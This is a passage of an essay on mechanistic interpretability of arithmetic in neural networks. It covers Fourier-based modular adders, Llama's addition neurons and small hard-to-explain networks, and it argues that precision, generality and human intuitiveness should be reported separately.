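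The network has no generality beyond the table. Its input has places only for the numbers 0 to 112, so it cannot take 200 as an input, and the input cannot specify a different modulus. The sum of 58 and 67 is 24 modulo 101, but the network can only output 12, the sum modulo 113. The Clock is a general method that works for every modulus, but any one network that uses it works for only one, so each modulus requires a newly trained network.

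Most of the evidence about other tasks comes from Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They trained similar networks modulo 97 on various formulas in a and b. To test whether a learned representation is useful elsewhere, they copied the embedding from a network trained on one task, kept it fixed, and trained the rest of the network on another task. The table shows the smallest share of all pairs that was enough for the network to generalise:

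| Task | New embedding | Embedding from addition | Embedding from multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | never |
| ab + b | 50% | never | 40% |
| (a + b)² | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| a² − b² | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| a³ + ab | 90% | never | never |

The circular embeddings that networks learn for addition help with closely related arithmetic problems but mostly hinder others. They even hinder plain multiplication, which networks can learn with a fixed random embedding. By contrast, Llama uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months and hours.

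Furuta and colleagues also copied everything between the embedding and the output layer into new networks. The part copied from a subtraction network didn't help a new network learn addition, which they take as a sign that the two tasks use quite different algorithms. But it didn't help a new network learn subtraction either, so the failure is poor evidence of a difference. When they trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, the scores for addition and subtraction showed the same wave patterns.

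### Where the Fourier account stops

Furuta and colleagues found recognisable wave patterns for every formula on which their networks generalised. But as with the Clock and the Pizza, networks with similar patterns may combine their waves differently.

Sometimes the missing steps can be filled in. When a network learns a² + b², its embedding contains mostly cosines, spread over all frequencies, while its output weights use only a few frequencies. Gromov's recipe for this task, which replaces a with a² in the input weights, would produce a similar pattern. The cosines would appear because a and −a have the same square, and a cosine is the same for both while a sine changes sign. The waves are regular in a², so they look scattered when plotted against a. Multiplication also uses all frequencies until researchers relabel the numbers by their discrete logarithms. A confusing spectrum may therefore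 only mean that the researcher has put the numbers in an unhelpful order.

No clear pattern appeared for a² + ab + b². Furuta and colleagues contrast it with formulas that can be factorised, such as (a + b)², which networks learn easily. But ordinary factorisation can't fully explain the difference, because a² + ab + b² also factorises modulo 97, into (a − 35b)(a − 61b).

Another property fits the results better. The formulas that the networks learned from 30% of the pairs can all be computed from a single sum of one term that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. For (a + b)², the network can add a and b, then look up the square. For a² − b², it can convert a to a² and b to −b², then add. The formulas a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab have no obvious form like this, and the networks needed 80% and 90% of the pairs to learn them. The networks never learned a³ + ab² + b.

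The difficulty is that training does not always find the solutions that networks can represent. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* combines hand-written solutions for addition and multiplication into networks that can compute any modular polynomial, including ones that earlier work had considered unlearnable. Training on related tasks can help. Furuta and colleagues' network learned a² + ab + b² more easily when it trained on a² + b² and (a + b)² at the same time. Those two formulas add up to twice the harder one, which may be why they helped.

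Furuta and colleagues acknowledge that they could derive exact algorithms in only a few cases. For most of the other formulas, the evidence shows that the network generalises and which frequencies it uses, but not how it computes the answer from the two inputs.

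## What makes a mechanism easy or hard for people to follow

Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* separates three things people mean when they call a model transparent. Simulatability means that a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and step has a meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove what it will produce. How well the circle-based adder meets these criteria depends on whether one looks at the trained network or at the formula researchers extracted from it.

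### Stepping through an adder

No one could reasonably step through the transformer that adds modulo 113 by hand. Its neuron layer alone has 128 × 512 input weights and as many output weights, about 131,000 in total. At one multiplication every five seconds, working through that layer for a single sum would take about 180 hours. The formula with five frequencies needs only five combined angles, plus five cosines for each of the 113 possible answers, which is tedious but possible in an afternoon with a calculator.

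A single entry of the network's embedding means nothing, but certain directions in it correspond to a sine or a cosine, and most neurons have a simple formula. The heuristic description of Llama3-8B is instead easier to understand in its parts than as a whole. Most of its 3,200 neurons have a simple label, such as "result ends in 5", but no one could add up 3,200 contributions in their head. Lipton likewise argues that decision trees and lists of rules can grow so large that a compact neural network is more transparent.

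He also warns that the meaning of a weight can depend on the rest of the model. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The neurons that combine permutations depend on each other in a similar way, because the five values in one neuron give the right answer only if the other neurons use the same five.

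The philosopher Henk de Regt proposes a less demanding test, under which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can foresee its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, applies this test to models of the brain and notes that the result depends on the scientists' skills and background knowledge.

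The circle-based adders are fairly legible to anyone comfortable with angles, even though hardly anyone adding on paper would think of them. Without calculating any cosines, such a reader can see that a Pizza network with one circle will do poorly at adding numbers on opposite sides of it, and why a model that uses a helix should be off by 10 more often than by 1.

### Addition without carries in human engineering

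People have designed adders on similar principles. In 2000, Thomas Draper described a way for a quantum computer to add without carrying. A quantum Fourier transform first turns one number into a set of angles, one for each quantum bit. The second number stays in binary, and its bits control how much each angle changes. The inverse transform converts the angles back into binary. This method avoids the extra quantum bits that a column-style adder needs for carries.

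With four quantum bits, the angles are positions on circles of period 2, 4, 8 and 16. This is how the method adds 5 and 6:

| Period | Angle of 5 | Turn for 6 | Combined angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 4 | 90° | 180° | 270° |
| 8 | 225° | 270° | 135° |
| 16 | 112.5° | 135° | 247.5° |

The combined angles represent 11. Like the Clock, Draper's adder adds numbers by adding angles, and sums that are too large wrap round automatically. Like the helix, it uses several periods that suit a number base. But a quantum computer can turn an angle directly, so the adder doesn't have to build products of sines and cosines out of neurons. It also recovers the digits of the answer at the end, whereas a network scores every candidate answer.

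Residue number systems are an older design that engineers have used in signal-processing hardware. They rely on the Chinese remainder theorem and store a number only as its remainders. With the divisors 5, 7 and 9, for example, 58 becomes (3, 2, 4) and 67 becomes (2, 4, 4). Adding each pair and taking the remainder again gives (0, 6, 8), and the only whole number below 315 with these remainders is 125. No carry passes from one remainder to another, so three small circuits can work at the same time.

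But sizes are hard to compare in this notation. 126 is (1, 0, 0), which doesn't look any larger than 125, which is (0, 6, 8). The circles in a language model have a similar weakness, so the helix also needs a line.

Hardware that uses a residue system needs all three remainders, because a single one, such as the remainder after division by 5, leaves many possible numbers. A network that adds modulo a prime, by contrast, could work with a single circle if its values were exact.

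Even when the modulus can be factored, networks don't divide the work as an engineer would. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 15, treating each number as a pair of remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5. Each neuron learned a single frequency, and the neurons spread almost evenly over the 14 available. Two of these frequencies depend only on the remainder modulo 3, and four depend only on the remainder modulo 5. The other eight depend on both, so more than half of the neurons combine information that a residue circuit would keep separate.

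### Repeating codes in animal brains

In 2005, the laboratory of Edvard and May-Britt Moser reported a repeating code for position in the brains of rats. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is at one of many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. The spacing of this pattern differs between cells. Cells with the same spacing indicate where the animal is within a repeating tile, much as a circle of period 10 gives a number's last digit. Cells with other spacings help determine which tile the animal is in.

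When a rat takes a step, its position shifts by the same distance in every grid-cell pattern, so the code can add the movement without carrying from one pattern to another. Ila Fiete and colleagues compared this code to a residue number system in 2008. Researchers have since recorded similar cells in people.

The resemblance between grid cells and these networks is limited. Grid cells track a continuous position in two dimensions and update it as the animal moves, while the networks combine two separate symbols in one pass. It is still uncertain how the rest of the brain combines signals from grid cells with different spacings, and none of this is evidence that people add numbers on circles. But calling these mechanisms "non-human" is misleading if readers take it to mean that nothing in a human brain works in a similar way. The mechanisms are unlike the methods people deliberately follow.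 As Lipton notes, people may also make decisions differently from how they describe making them, and the same is true of the language model that describes carrying.

An example from neuroscience also gives reason to be cautious about elegant descriptions. For nearly three decades, researchers worked out intended arm movements from activity in the motor cortex, using a method that Chirimuuta regards as highly intelligible. The method assumes each cell has a preferred direction and its activity follows the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended movement. Adding up one arrow per cell then gives the direction of the movement, rather like the arrows of the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

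Neuroscientists now think that typical cells don't follow a cosine and that their preferred directions are not evenly spread. Newer methods predict movements better but are harder to understand. A description in terms of circles can therefore be useful and easy to follow without accurately describing the individual cells, and the same could be true for a network's neurons.

### Why waves suit the task

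Circles seem an odd basis for addition because people encounter numbers as quantities or strings of digits. The small networks receive arbitrary symbols, so they can learn structure only from the table of answers. This table has a symmetry, in that adding 1 to both the first number and the answer in every entry keeps all the entries correct.

Waves fit this symmetry well. Shifting a wave by one number doesn't change its frequency, so every shifted copy is a combination of one sine and one cosine. Most other patterns need many more functions. For example, the shifted copies of a pattern that is 1 at 58 and 0 elsewhere don't overlap, so each needs its own function. Irreps have the same advantage in other groups, because combining every element with a fixed one only mixes the entries of an irrep's matrices among themselves.

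The symmetry explains why waves are convenient, but not why training should produce them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They used the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers, measured on the question in the table where this difference is smallest. Larger weights can increase any positive margin, so the researchers limited the total size of the weights and asked which networks have the largest margin.

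For a layer of squaring neurons, all the networks with the largest margin provably have the same structure. Each neuron uses one frequency, its output phase is the sum of its two input phases, and every frequency appears somewhere in the network. Gromov had already written down a version of this solution by hand. Some networks that don't use clean waves also answer every question correctly, but with smaller margins.

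A neuron contributes most to the right answer's lead when it uses a single frequency. Its average contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three amplitudes, one from each of the neuron's lists of weights. The sum of the squared amplitudes is limited, so if a neuron divides that total equally between two frequencies, each amplitude shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2. The two products then add up to about 71% of what a single frequency would give.

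The theorem comes with several assumptions:

- The training data contain the whole table of answers.
- The layer has at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, or 448 for p = 113.
- The limit on the weights uses an unusual measure of size, which cubes the length of each neuron's list of weights before adding them up.
- Training finds the best possible network under a very weak penalty on large weights. The proof doesn't show that it will, although the networks in the experiments came close.

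With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of the power in a typical neuron's input weights, instead of nearly all of it. Nanda and colleagues' transformer fits the theorem less well, because it uses five frequencies rather than all 56. The theorem explains well why individual neurons specialise, but not how many frequencies a transformer keeps.

Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for permutations of up to five items. Each neuron in the best networks uses a single irrep, and every irrep appears except the one that assigns 1 to every permutation. For five items, the proof applies only to networks with at least 1,190 squaring neurons, while the network that three teams disagreed about had 128 ReLU neurons. The theorem also can't settle that dispute, because both the matrix and coset descriptions allow neurons that use one irrep.

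### How one frequency wins

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* follows a network through training. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. While all the weights are small, the frequencies don't interact, and each one's growth depends on its own size and on how well its input and output phases match.

Once the phases match, a frequency grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size. If two matched frequencies compete in one neuron and one starts 10% larger, it will have grown a hundredfold by the time the other has grown tenfold. The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins. It also links this process to the margin, because while the weights are small, reducing the ordinary training loss is almost the same as increasing the correct answer's average lead over the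 other answers.

The paper also derives the combined output of many such neurons. If all frequencies count equally and the phases are evenly spread, the right answer to 58 + 67 modulo 113, which is 12, scores 55.5 on a scale where most wrong answers score −1. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 3 and 21, with 27.25 each. These are the answers to 58 + 58 and 67 + 67. A person would be unlikely to confuse 58 + 67 with 58 + 58, but anyone who knows the formula can predict which wrong answers will score highest.

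This theory also assumes squaring neurons, the full table and very small starting weights, and it covers only the early part of training. An experiment suggests squaring neurons are a reasonable substitute for ReLUs. The researchers trained a ReLU network modulo 23 and then replaced its ReLUs with other functions. The network still got every answer right with |x| or x², but its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x or x³. The network evidently depends on the part of a neuron's response that is the same for x and −x.

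In June 2026, He and colleagues, largely the same team, extended the theory to every finite group. They proved that training from random weights almost always drives each neuron to a single irrep, together with its mirror image if it has one. They also proved that the neuron's weights have the same simple form as in Wu and colleagues' ρ-set circuit, with two vectors for each list of weights, although a 4 × 4 irrep would allow much more complicated combinations. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the vectors come from a small set or that different neurons share a direction, both of which the circuit needs.

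The proof relies on an approximation to the loss that is accurate while the scores are small. It also separates training into two stages, in which the neurons first settle into their patterns and then grow. He and colleagues proved that the finished network answers every question correctly for groups in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter. For other groups, they rely on experiments.

They also found that irreps with larger matrices tend to take up more neurons, because they make up a larger share of the random starting weights. This can't explain why networks trained on permutations of five items favor one irrep with 4 × 4 matrices over the other, since both should start with the same share. So researchers can't yet predict everything that training will produce, even on these tasks, where theory has come closest to Lipton's algorithmic transparency.

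### Small networks that resist explanation

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. *AlgZoo*, the post that introduced them, focuses on recurrent networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers more or less understood a network with 32 weights, but failed to fully understand one with 432.

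The smallest network in the post has ten weights and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions. In each region, the network compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. This comparison is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, the multipliers differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network can only be wrong when the two numbers are almost equal.

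This explanation is complete, but it covers the cases one by one, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to keep the analysis short.

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons and finds the second-largest of ten numbers correctly 95.3% of the time. Some of its neurons approximate the largest number in a list with one entry left out, which is a sensible way to approach the task. In the list 3, 9, 5, for example, leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 5, the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. They could explain five of the trained network's neurons this way, but most of the other 11 are densely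 connected and didn't match anything in the handmade network.

Under ARC's strict standard for understanding, an explanation should let researchers estimate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as they could by testing it on random examples. The leave-one-out idea might already explain a good deal by a looser standard, but researchers can't tell from it when the network will fail, and being able to tell is part of legibility.

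The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The neuron layer of the modulo-113 transformer has about 300 times as many weights as this network, yet researchers understand it much better. A few formulas describe most of its neurons, and the same pattern repeats at each frequency.

### Brackets that cancel

A network can also solve a task perfectly even when examining its individual parts doesn't show how. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that predict the next symbol in sequences of brackets. In a valid sequence, each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so "[()]" is allowed but "([)]" is not. A programmer would keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives, so the top bracket is always the next one to close.

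Earlier research found stack-like attention patterns, in which the network attends mainly to the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that were at least 97% accurate and found that most of them have no such pattern. Their attention patterns also vary widely between networks that perform equally well.

They then worked out what the second attention layer has to do if the first layer supplies only the type and depth of each bracket. It must satisfy a balance condition, which in effect requires that a matching pair not affect later predictions. After "[({}", for example, the contributions of "{" and "}" should cancel, leaving "[" at depth 1 and "(" at depth 2. The rest of the network can then identify "(" as the deeper of the two and predict ")".

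Attention that gives every bracket the same weight can satisfy this condition, and with suitable weights elsewhere, the network can make the best possible predictions for sequences of any length. But a plot of this attention would be uniform, so someone looking for a stack would probably conclude that the layer does nothing useful. In the experiments, networks with more balanced attention tended to generalise better, and training for more balance improved their performance on longer sequences.

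The proof covers only two-layer networks with a simplified first layer, and it uses a different loss from the experiments. The researchers say their results don't contradict work that analyses whole circuits. They criticize conclusions drawn from one attention head or one table of weights. The rule that matching pairs cancel is short and easy to understand, but it describes how several parts work together, so it can't be found by studying any one part.

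### Learning from a machine

If legibility depends on training, a mechanism that seems strange at first may become familiar. Children have to learn column addition, and it seems natural to adults partly because they have practised it so often. Many people could learn the Clock too, although they would find it a slow way to add.

Chess is a harder test because no one has a short formula for what a strong chess network knows. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting new concepts from it and chose positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving them. The researchers conclude that some of AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond what people already knew, but that people can still learn it.

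The study shows that people can learn something useful from a network's internal concepts, but it is weaker evidence that they can understand its mechanism. A grandmaster might find better moves without being able to say what the concept is, or might reach the same moves by different reasoning. Even a player who finds the right move might be unable to follow the network's calculation or predict its mistakes. The four players were among the strongest in the world, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary players could learn the same concepts.

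## Does the algorithm-or-heuristics question confuse three questions?

Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in GPT-J as a bag of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the same model adds with the Clock. Someone who reads only the first paper will probably expect GPT-J to fail on unusual sums, and someone who reads only the second will expect a dependable method. But the choice of word changes nothing about which sums the model gets right. The argument that the two words confuse three questions goes like this:

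1. "Algorithm" suggests a method that is exact, works for a wide range of inputs and resembles something a person would write.
2. "Heuristic" suggests a rough and narrow method, and a whole bag of them suggests something nobody can follow.
3. Precision, generality and human intuitiveness can vary separately.
4. So if researchers establish one of these properties and report it with either word, readers tend to assume the others as well.

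The first two steps are about how people use words, and they are supported by examples rather than a survey of what readers infer. Nikankin and colleagues illustrate "algorithm" with the column addition that children learn, and Mitchell contrasts heuristics with "human-like internal models". The second step is weaker than the first, because a single heuristic, such as the Othello network's rule about A4, is often easier to follow than an algorithm. Heuristics seem opaque because people lose track when thousands of them act at once.

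The third step requires only that a mechanism can have one of the properties without another. If it can, evidence for one property doesn't establish the others, even if the properties are statistically related. How often the inference goes wrong is a separate question.

### Where papers run the properties together

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call one version of the mistake mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that "any substantive difference in strategy counts as evidence that the model's solution lacks generality". Their example is a hypothetical model that adds by a general method people don't use, perhaps better than people do. They also answer the objection that human thought is the only undisputed example of thought based on language, and therefore the right yardstick. In their view, researchers can use human abilities to decide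 what to look for first, but a model doesn't have to match those abilities to count as competent.

Millière and Rathkopf separate generality from resemblance to people. However, they propose looking for a "robust, generalizable strategy" instead, which again combines precision with generality. A times table, for example, is robust but doesn't generalise.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the bias more broadly, to include judging models by standards that people themselves fail to meet. That broader part applies to arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama3-8B's mistakes with the robustness of a real algorithm, but people who know column addition make mistakes too.

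The opposite mistake is to treat legibility as a sign of competence. A network trained on Othello moves could track the board just as reliably in a form that people find unreadable. Yet in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz cite legibility in reply to a sceptic who doubts that such a network really represents the board. Researchers could read the state of each square from the network's internal values with very simple classifiers, and Beckmann and Queloz write that "where the skeptic expects uninterpretable 'spaghetti code,' we find an intelligible structure". A much better argument, also among the three they give, is that when researchers changed the network's internal board, it chose moves that were legal only on the changed board.

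Queloz and Beckmann both make and avoid this kind of mistake in a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). They say that the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B implement a "truly general and reliable algorithm". The use of the same neurons on several tasks is evidence that the algorithm is general, but its reliability needs separate evidence.

The paper also warns against what it calls the heuristic exclusion fallacy, which is finding a rough rule inside a model and concluding that the whole method is unsound. Its counterexample is Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths for 36 + 59, which find the answer together although neither finds it alone. The mistake is "treating heuristics as alternatives to sound circuitry when they are constituents of it".

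### Eight cases rated separately

Seven of the eight cases in the table below are familiar from research on arithmetic, permutations and small networks. The eighth is a film-review classifier, which Queloz and Beckmann use as an example of a shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and it did so reliably. But some attention heads influenced the classification based on actors' names, because certain names were associated with good or bad reviews in the training data.

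| Mechanism | Precision | Generality | Human intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle-based adder modulo 113 | High. It answers all 12,769 questions correctly. | Narrow. It has one fixed modulus and can't take a number above 112. | Low. People count or carry, and don't multiply cosines. |
| Five-vector circuit for permutations | High in 55 of 100 networks. For these, a proof guarantees 91.7% accuracy on average. | Narrow. Each network handles a single group. | Doubtful. The scoring is strange, but each neuron tests a simple condition, such as whether item 5 comes first. |
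| Rule for greatest common divisors in base 10 | Doubtful. It is almost always right if the answer is on its list of divisors, and wrong otherwise. | Partial. It takes numbers up to a million but gets only 13 of the first 100 divisors right. | Doubtful. People also use last digits to test divisibility, but no one knows how the network does it. |
| Llama-3.1-8B's 28 addition neurons | Fairly high. With the rest of their layer switched off, the model still gets 86% of sums right. | Broad. They add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. | Low. Hardly anyone would add months on circles of period 20 or 50. |
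| Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths for 36 + 59 | No rating. Tracing one sum doesn't show how often the method works. | Doubtful. The step for 6 and 9 also helps to date a journal volume, but this is a single example. | High. People also combine a rough estimate with a last digit. |
| Straight line in GPT-J | Low. Adding positions along it gives the right sum less than 20% of the time. | Fairly broad. It covers every number from 0 to 99. | High. Children learn to add on a number line. |
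| Actors' names in film reviews | Doubtful. The classifier was reliable on ordinary reviews, but swapping a name often flipped its verdict. | Narrow. It works only while the same names go with the same verdicts. | High. People also judge films by their cast. |
| Network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest number | Fairly high. It is right 95.3% of the time. | Narrow. It takes lists of ten numbers. | No rating. Researchers could explain only five of its 16 neurons. |

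Judging a film by its cast is a familiar rule that covers few cases, while Llama's addition neurons are unfamiliar but work on several tasks. The straight line in GPT-J is much more intuitive than the adder modulo 113 but much less precise. None of the eight mechanisms rates highly on all three properties, so none has everything people expect of an "algorithm". Because the eight cases were hand-picked, they show that these combinations exist but not how common they are.

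The ratings for generality also depend on what a network is compared with. The network that adds modulo 113 is narrow compared with a person, but it covers every entry in its own addition table.

### Crisp concepts, compact circuits and parallel mechanisms

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, expects models' concepts to eventually become clear but unfamiliar as models improve, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). In his view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are messier because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. As models improve further, they develop "crisper, clearer, more interpretable concepts". Olah's example is the image classifier InceptionV1, which is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expects this trend to end around human-level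 performance, as models move on to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

Hubinger stressed that this was his own interpretation, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments on Hubinger's post. The researcher Daniel Filan later objected there that the evidence from image classifiers was weak. He argued that one can't reason confidently about a network's apparent concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. He added that a concept may be easy to understand but hard to find, just as neuroscientists can't read people's everyday concepts from the brain's wiring.

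The adder modulo 113 fits Olah's picture only if the picture is about performance on a particular task. The adder never makes a mistake on its addition table, so it is already past the human level at that task. If the picture is about a model's overall strength, it would not predict a crisp and alien method in such a tiny network.

Beckmann and Queloz give compactness a larger role in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding*, which distinguishes three levels of understanding in models. At the first level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, and at the second it connects things into facts. The highest level, principled understanding, requires a compact circuit that replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. Their main example is the adder modulo 113, which they argue meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding because it relies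 on true geometric relationships, unifies many facts and gets unseen cases right.

This is a reasonable use of "understanding" if the word means having found the structure of one table. It usually means more, since a person who understands modular addition can switch from modulus 113 to modulus 101. Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by calling such understanding "crystallized", meaning that it can't adapt after training.

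In 2025, Queloz and Beckmann were also warier of a mixture of mechanisms, which they thought undermines the trust that people place in "more parsimonious minds". By September 2026, they had dropped the demand for a single compact mechanism. They call language models polyphonic, because many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each new panel reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own, and no juror ever sees the whole case.

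Some of their evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone, each time penalising connections found in earlier searches. They found several sufficient sets with little overlap. This is good evidence that no single set is indispensable, but weaker evidence about which connections GPT-2 normally uses, because a search steered away from those connections may find a set that the model rarely uses.

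Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a reliable mechanism must also be active, receive the right information and control the output. They use "depth" for a mechanism's accuracy and generality, and "hold" for how reliably it governs the answer. Depth still combines two of the three properties, but none of the three covers hold. In one study they cite, language models failed almost completely at balancing brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

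Hold may also matter for the model that gave directions around Manhattan. Queloz and Beckmann report that, in forthcoming work with André Freitas, they recovered an accurate street map from the model's internal values. On detours and unusually long trips, the model seems to lose track of the taxi's position on that map. If other researchers confirm this, the model's failures on those trips were weak evidence that it had no coherent map.

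### Judging the explanation instead of the mechanism

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to list virtues that make one explanation of a network better than another, such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to predict new data. An explanation can have these virtues even if the mechanism it describes is a bad one.

Their definition of precision shows the difference. An explanation E is precise if it commits itself to definite predictions:

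$$\mathrm{Prec}(E) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(x \mid E)\big],$$

where the average is over the data x that one would expect if E were true. Take pairs of numbers whose greatest common divisor is 15. An explanation that says the base-10 network picks 1, 3, 5 or 15 at random has a precision of −2 bits per answer. Charton's rule says that the network always outputs 5, which gives it the highest possible precision of 0. Its prediction is almost always correct, and the network's answer is wrong.

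None of the virtues depends on whether a person would have thought of the mechanism. Familiarity can still influence the result through the prior, the probability that researchers give an explanation before they see the data. Someone who considers column addition likely from the start will need more evidence to accept a circle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between fit and complexity. A list of heuristics is easy to vary if researchers can add a new type of rule whenever a neuron doesn't fit.

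They favour compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a guaranteed accuracy. Jaburi had helped apply this method to the permutation networks, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the method does measure an explanation's quality separately from its appeal.

### Objections

Many researchers would reply that the properties usually occur together, so the ordinary words do little harm. The adder modulo 113 became compact and general in the same training run. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* summarises work by Merullo and colleagues, who found a related pattern in language models. They measured how much small changes to a weight increase the average loss over many inputs. Weights that matter only for a few inputs hardly affect this average. Removing these weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning.

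This supports a link between broad use and reasoning, but it doesn't involve what humans find intuitive. Merullo and colleagues also interpret the removed weights as supporting "recitation and brittle behaviors", although a model can recite a memorised sentence perfectly every time. Even a strong correlation has exceptions that matter. The sorting networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained all sorted random lists of 16 numbers perfectly, but only some could sort much longer lists. We would also need separate measurements to find out how strong the correlation is.

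One can also define "algorithm" without mentioning people, as a procedure of a few steps that accounts for a network's answers over a whole class of inputs. This is a fair reply to the first step of the argument. But under this definition the answers may be wrong and the class may be small, so calling something an algorithm no longer implies precision or generality either, which supports reporting precision and generality separately.

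The phrase "a few steps" also depends on people, because someone has to decide what counts as a step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore measure the length of an explanation relative to background knowledge. A table of all the answers modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, since each of the 12,769 entries needs nearly seven. The Clock's five frequencies and their weights fit into about 200 bits if the reader already knows about cosines. "Add and take the remainder" is shorter still, but the network doesn't work that way, so the shortest description of the answers need not describe the mechanism.

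Another objection is that people can learn anything compact, so "alien" only means "not yet familiar". Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, wrote under Hubinger's post that numerical code "isn't that alien to human comprehension". Olah hoped that people could understand the concepts of a strong Go program, but expected alien concepts to "take more and more effort to understand". Filan pointed out that Go players had learned from the moves of such programs, but knew of nothing they had learned from the programs' internals. In the later AlphaZero study, chess grandmasters did learn concepts from the program's internals.

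The objection is right that familiarity changes, so anyone rating human intuitiveness should specify whose intuition they mean. But compactness doesn't guarantee legibility. The procedures that computers use to scramble passwords fit on a few pages, and a programmer can follow every step, but by design, no one can predict the output without doing the whole calculation.

The objection about levels of description is harder to answer. The network that adds modulo 113 rotates points at one level of description and sums the outputs of hundreds of neurons at another. Describing it as a series of matrix multiplications is also correct, but that description fits every transformer, whether its answers are good or bad. Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that such a description settles what a model can do.

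Experiments can rule out some descriptions of a network. According to one standard that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss, each quantity in a description must correspond to particular parts of the network, and changing the quantity must have the same effect as changing those parts. Several descriptions may still pass, and some will seem more natural to people than others, so how intuitive an algorithm seems depends partly on how it is described.

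Precision and generality depend less on the level of description, because the network gets the same questions right however one describes it. But they do depend on where one takes the mechanism to end. In Llama, 28 neurons add months, and a later part of the model converts a sum of 14 into February. Including that later part makes the mechanism less precise and limits it to the calendar.

Most clean cases are small mathematical tasks, and the examples from medicine or everyday language are much less complete. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and upper abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check. As Queloz and Beckmann recount, the model suggested visual disturbances. It reached this answer through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed these features, the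 model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder.

A doctor would find this route natural. It isn't very general, since the connections concern one disease. Its precision is unrated because one case isn't enough to judge it and doctors may disagree about the best question to ask. The three questions still make sense here, but judging precision requires an agreed standard of correctness, which is unusually easy to find in arithmetic. The objection therefore limits how far anyone can generalise from the clean cases.

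### One finding reported separately

The phrase "truly general and reliable algorithm" leaves readers to work out what researchers have shown about Llama's addition neurons. A report that kept the properties apart, and included control of the output, could read as follows:

Llama-3.1-8B's method of addition can be assessed for precision, generality, human intuitiveness and control of the output. On precision, the model gets 95% of plain sums right. On questions that add at most one full cycle, it gets 82% right for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours, and many of the wrong months come from a later step, after the model has added correctly. The method is general in that largely the same 28 neurons contribute to all four kinds of question, though the evidence covers only addition in one model. It is partly intuitive to humans, since treating August as 8 is familiar. Adding on circles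 with periods from 2 to 100 is unfamiliar, but a reader who knows some trigonometry can follow it. The 28 neurons also help control the output, since switching them off reduces accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%.
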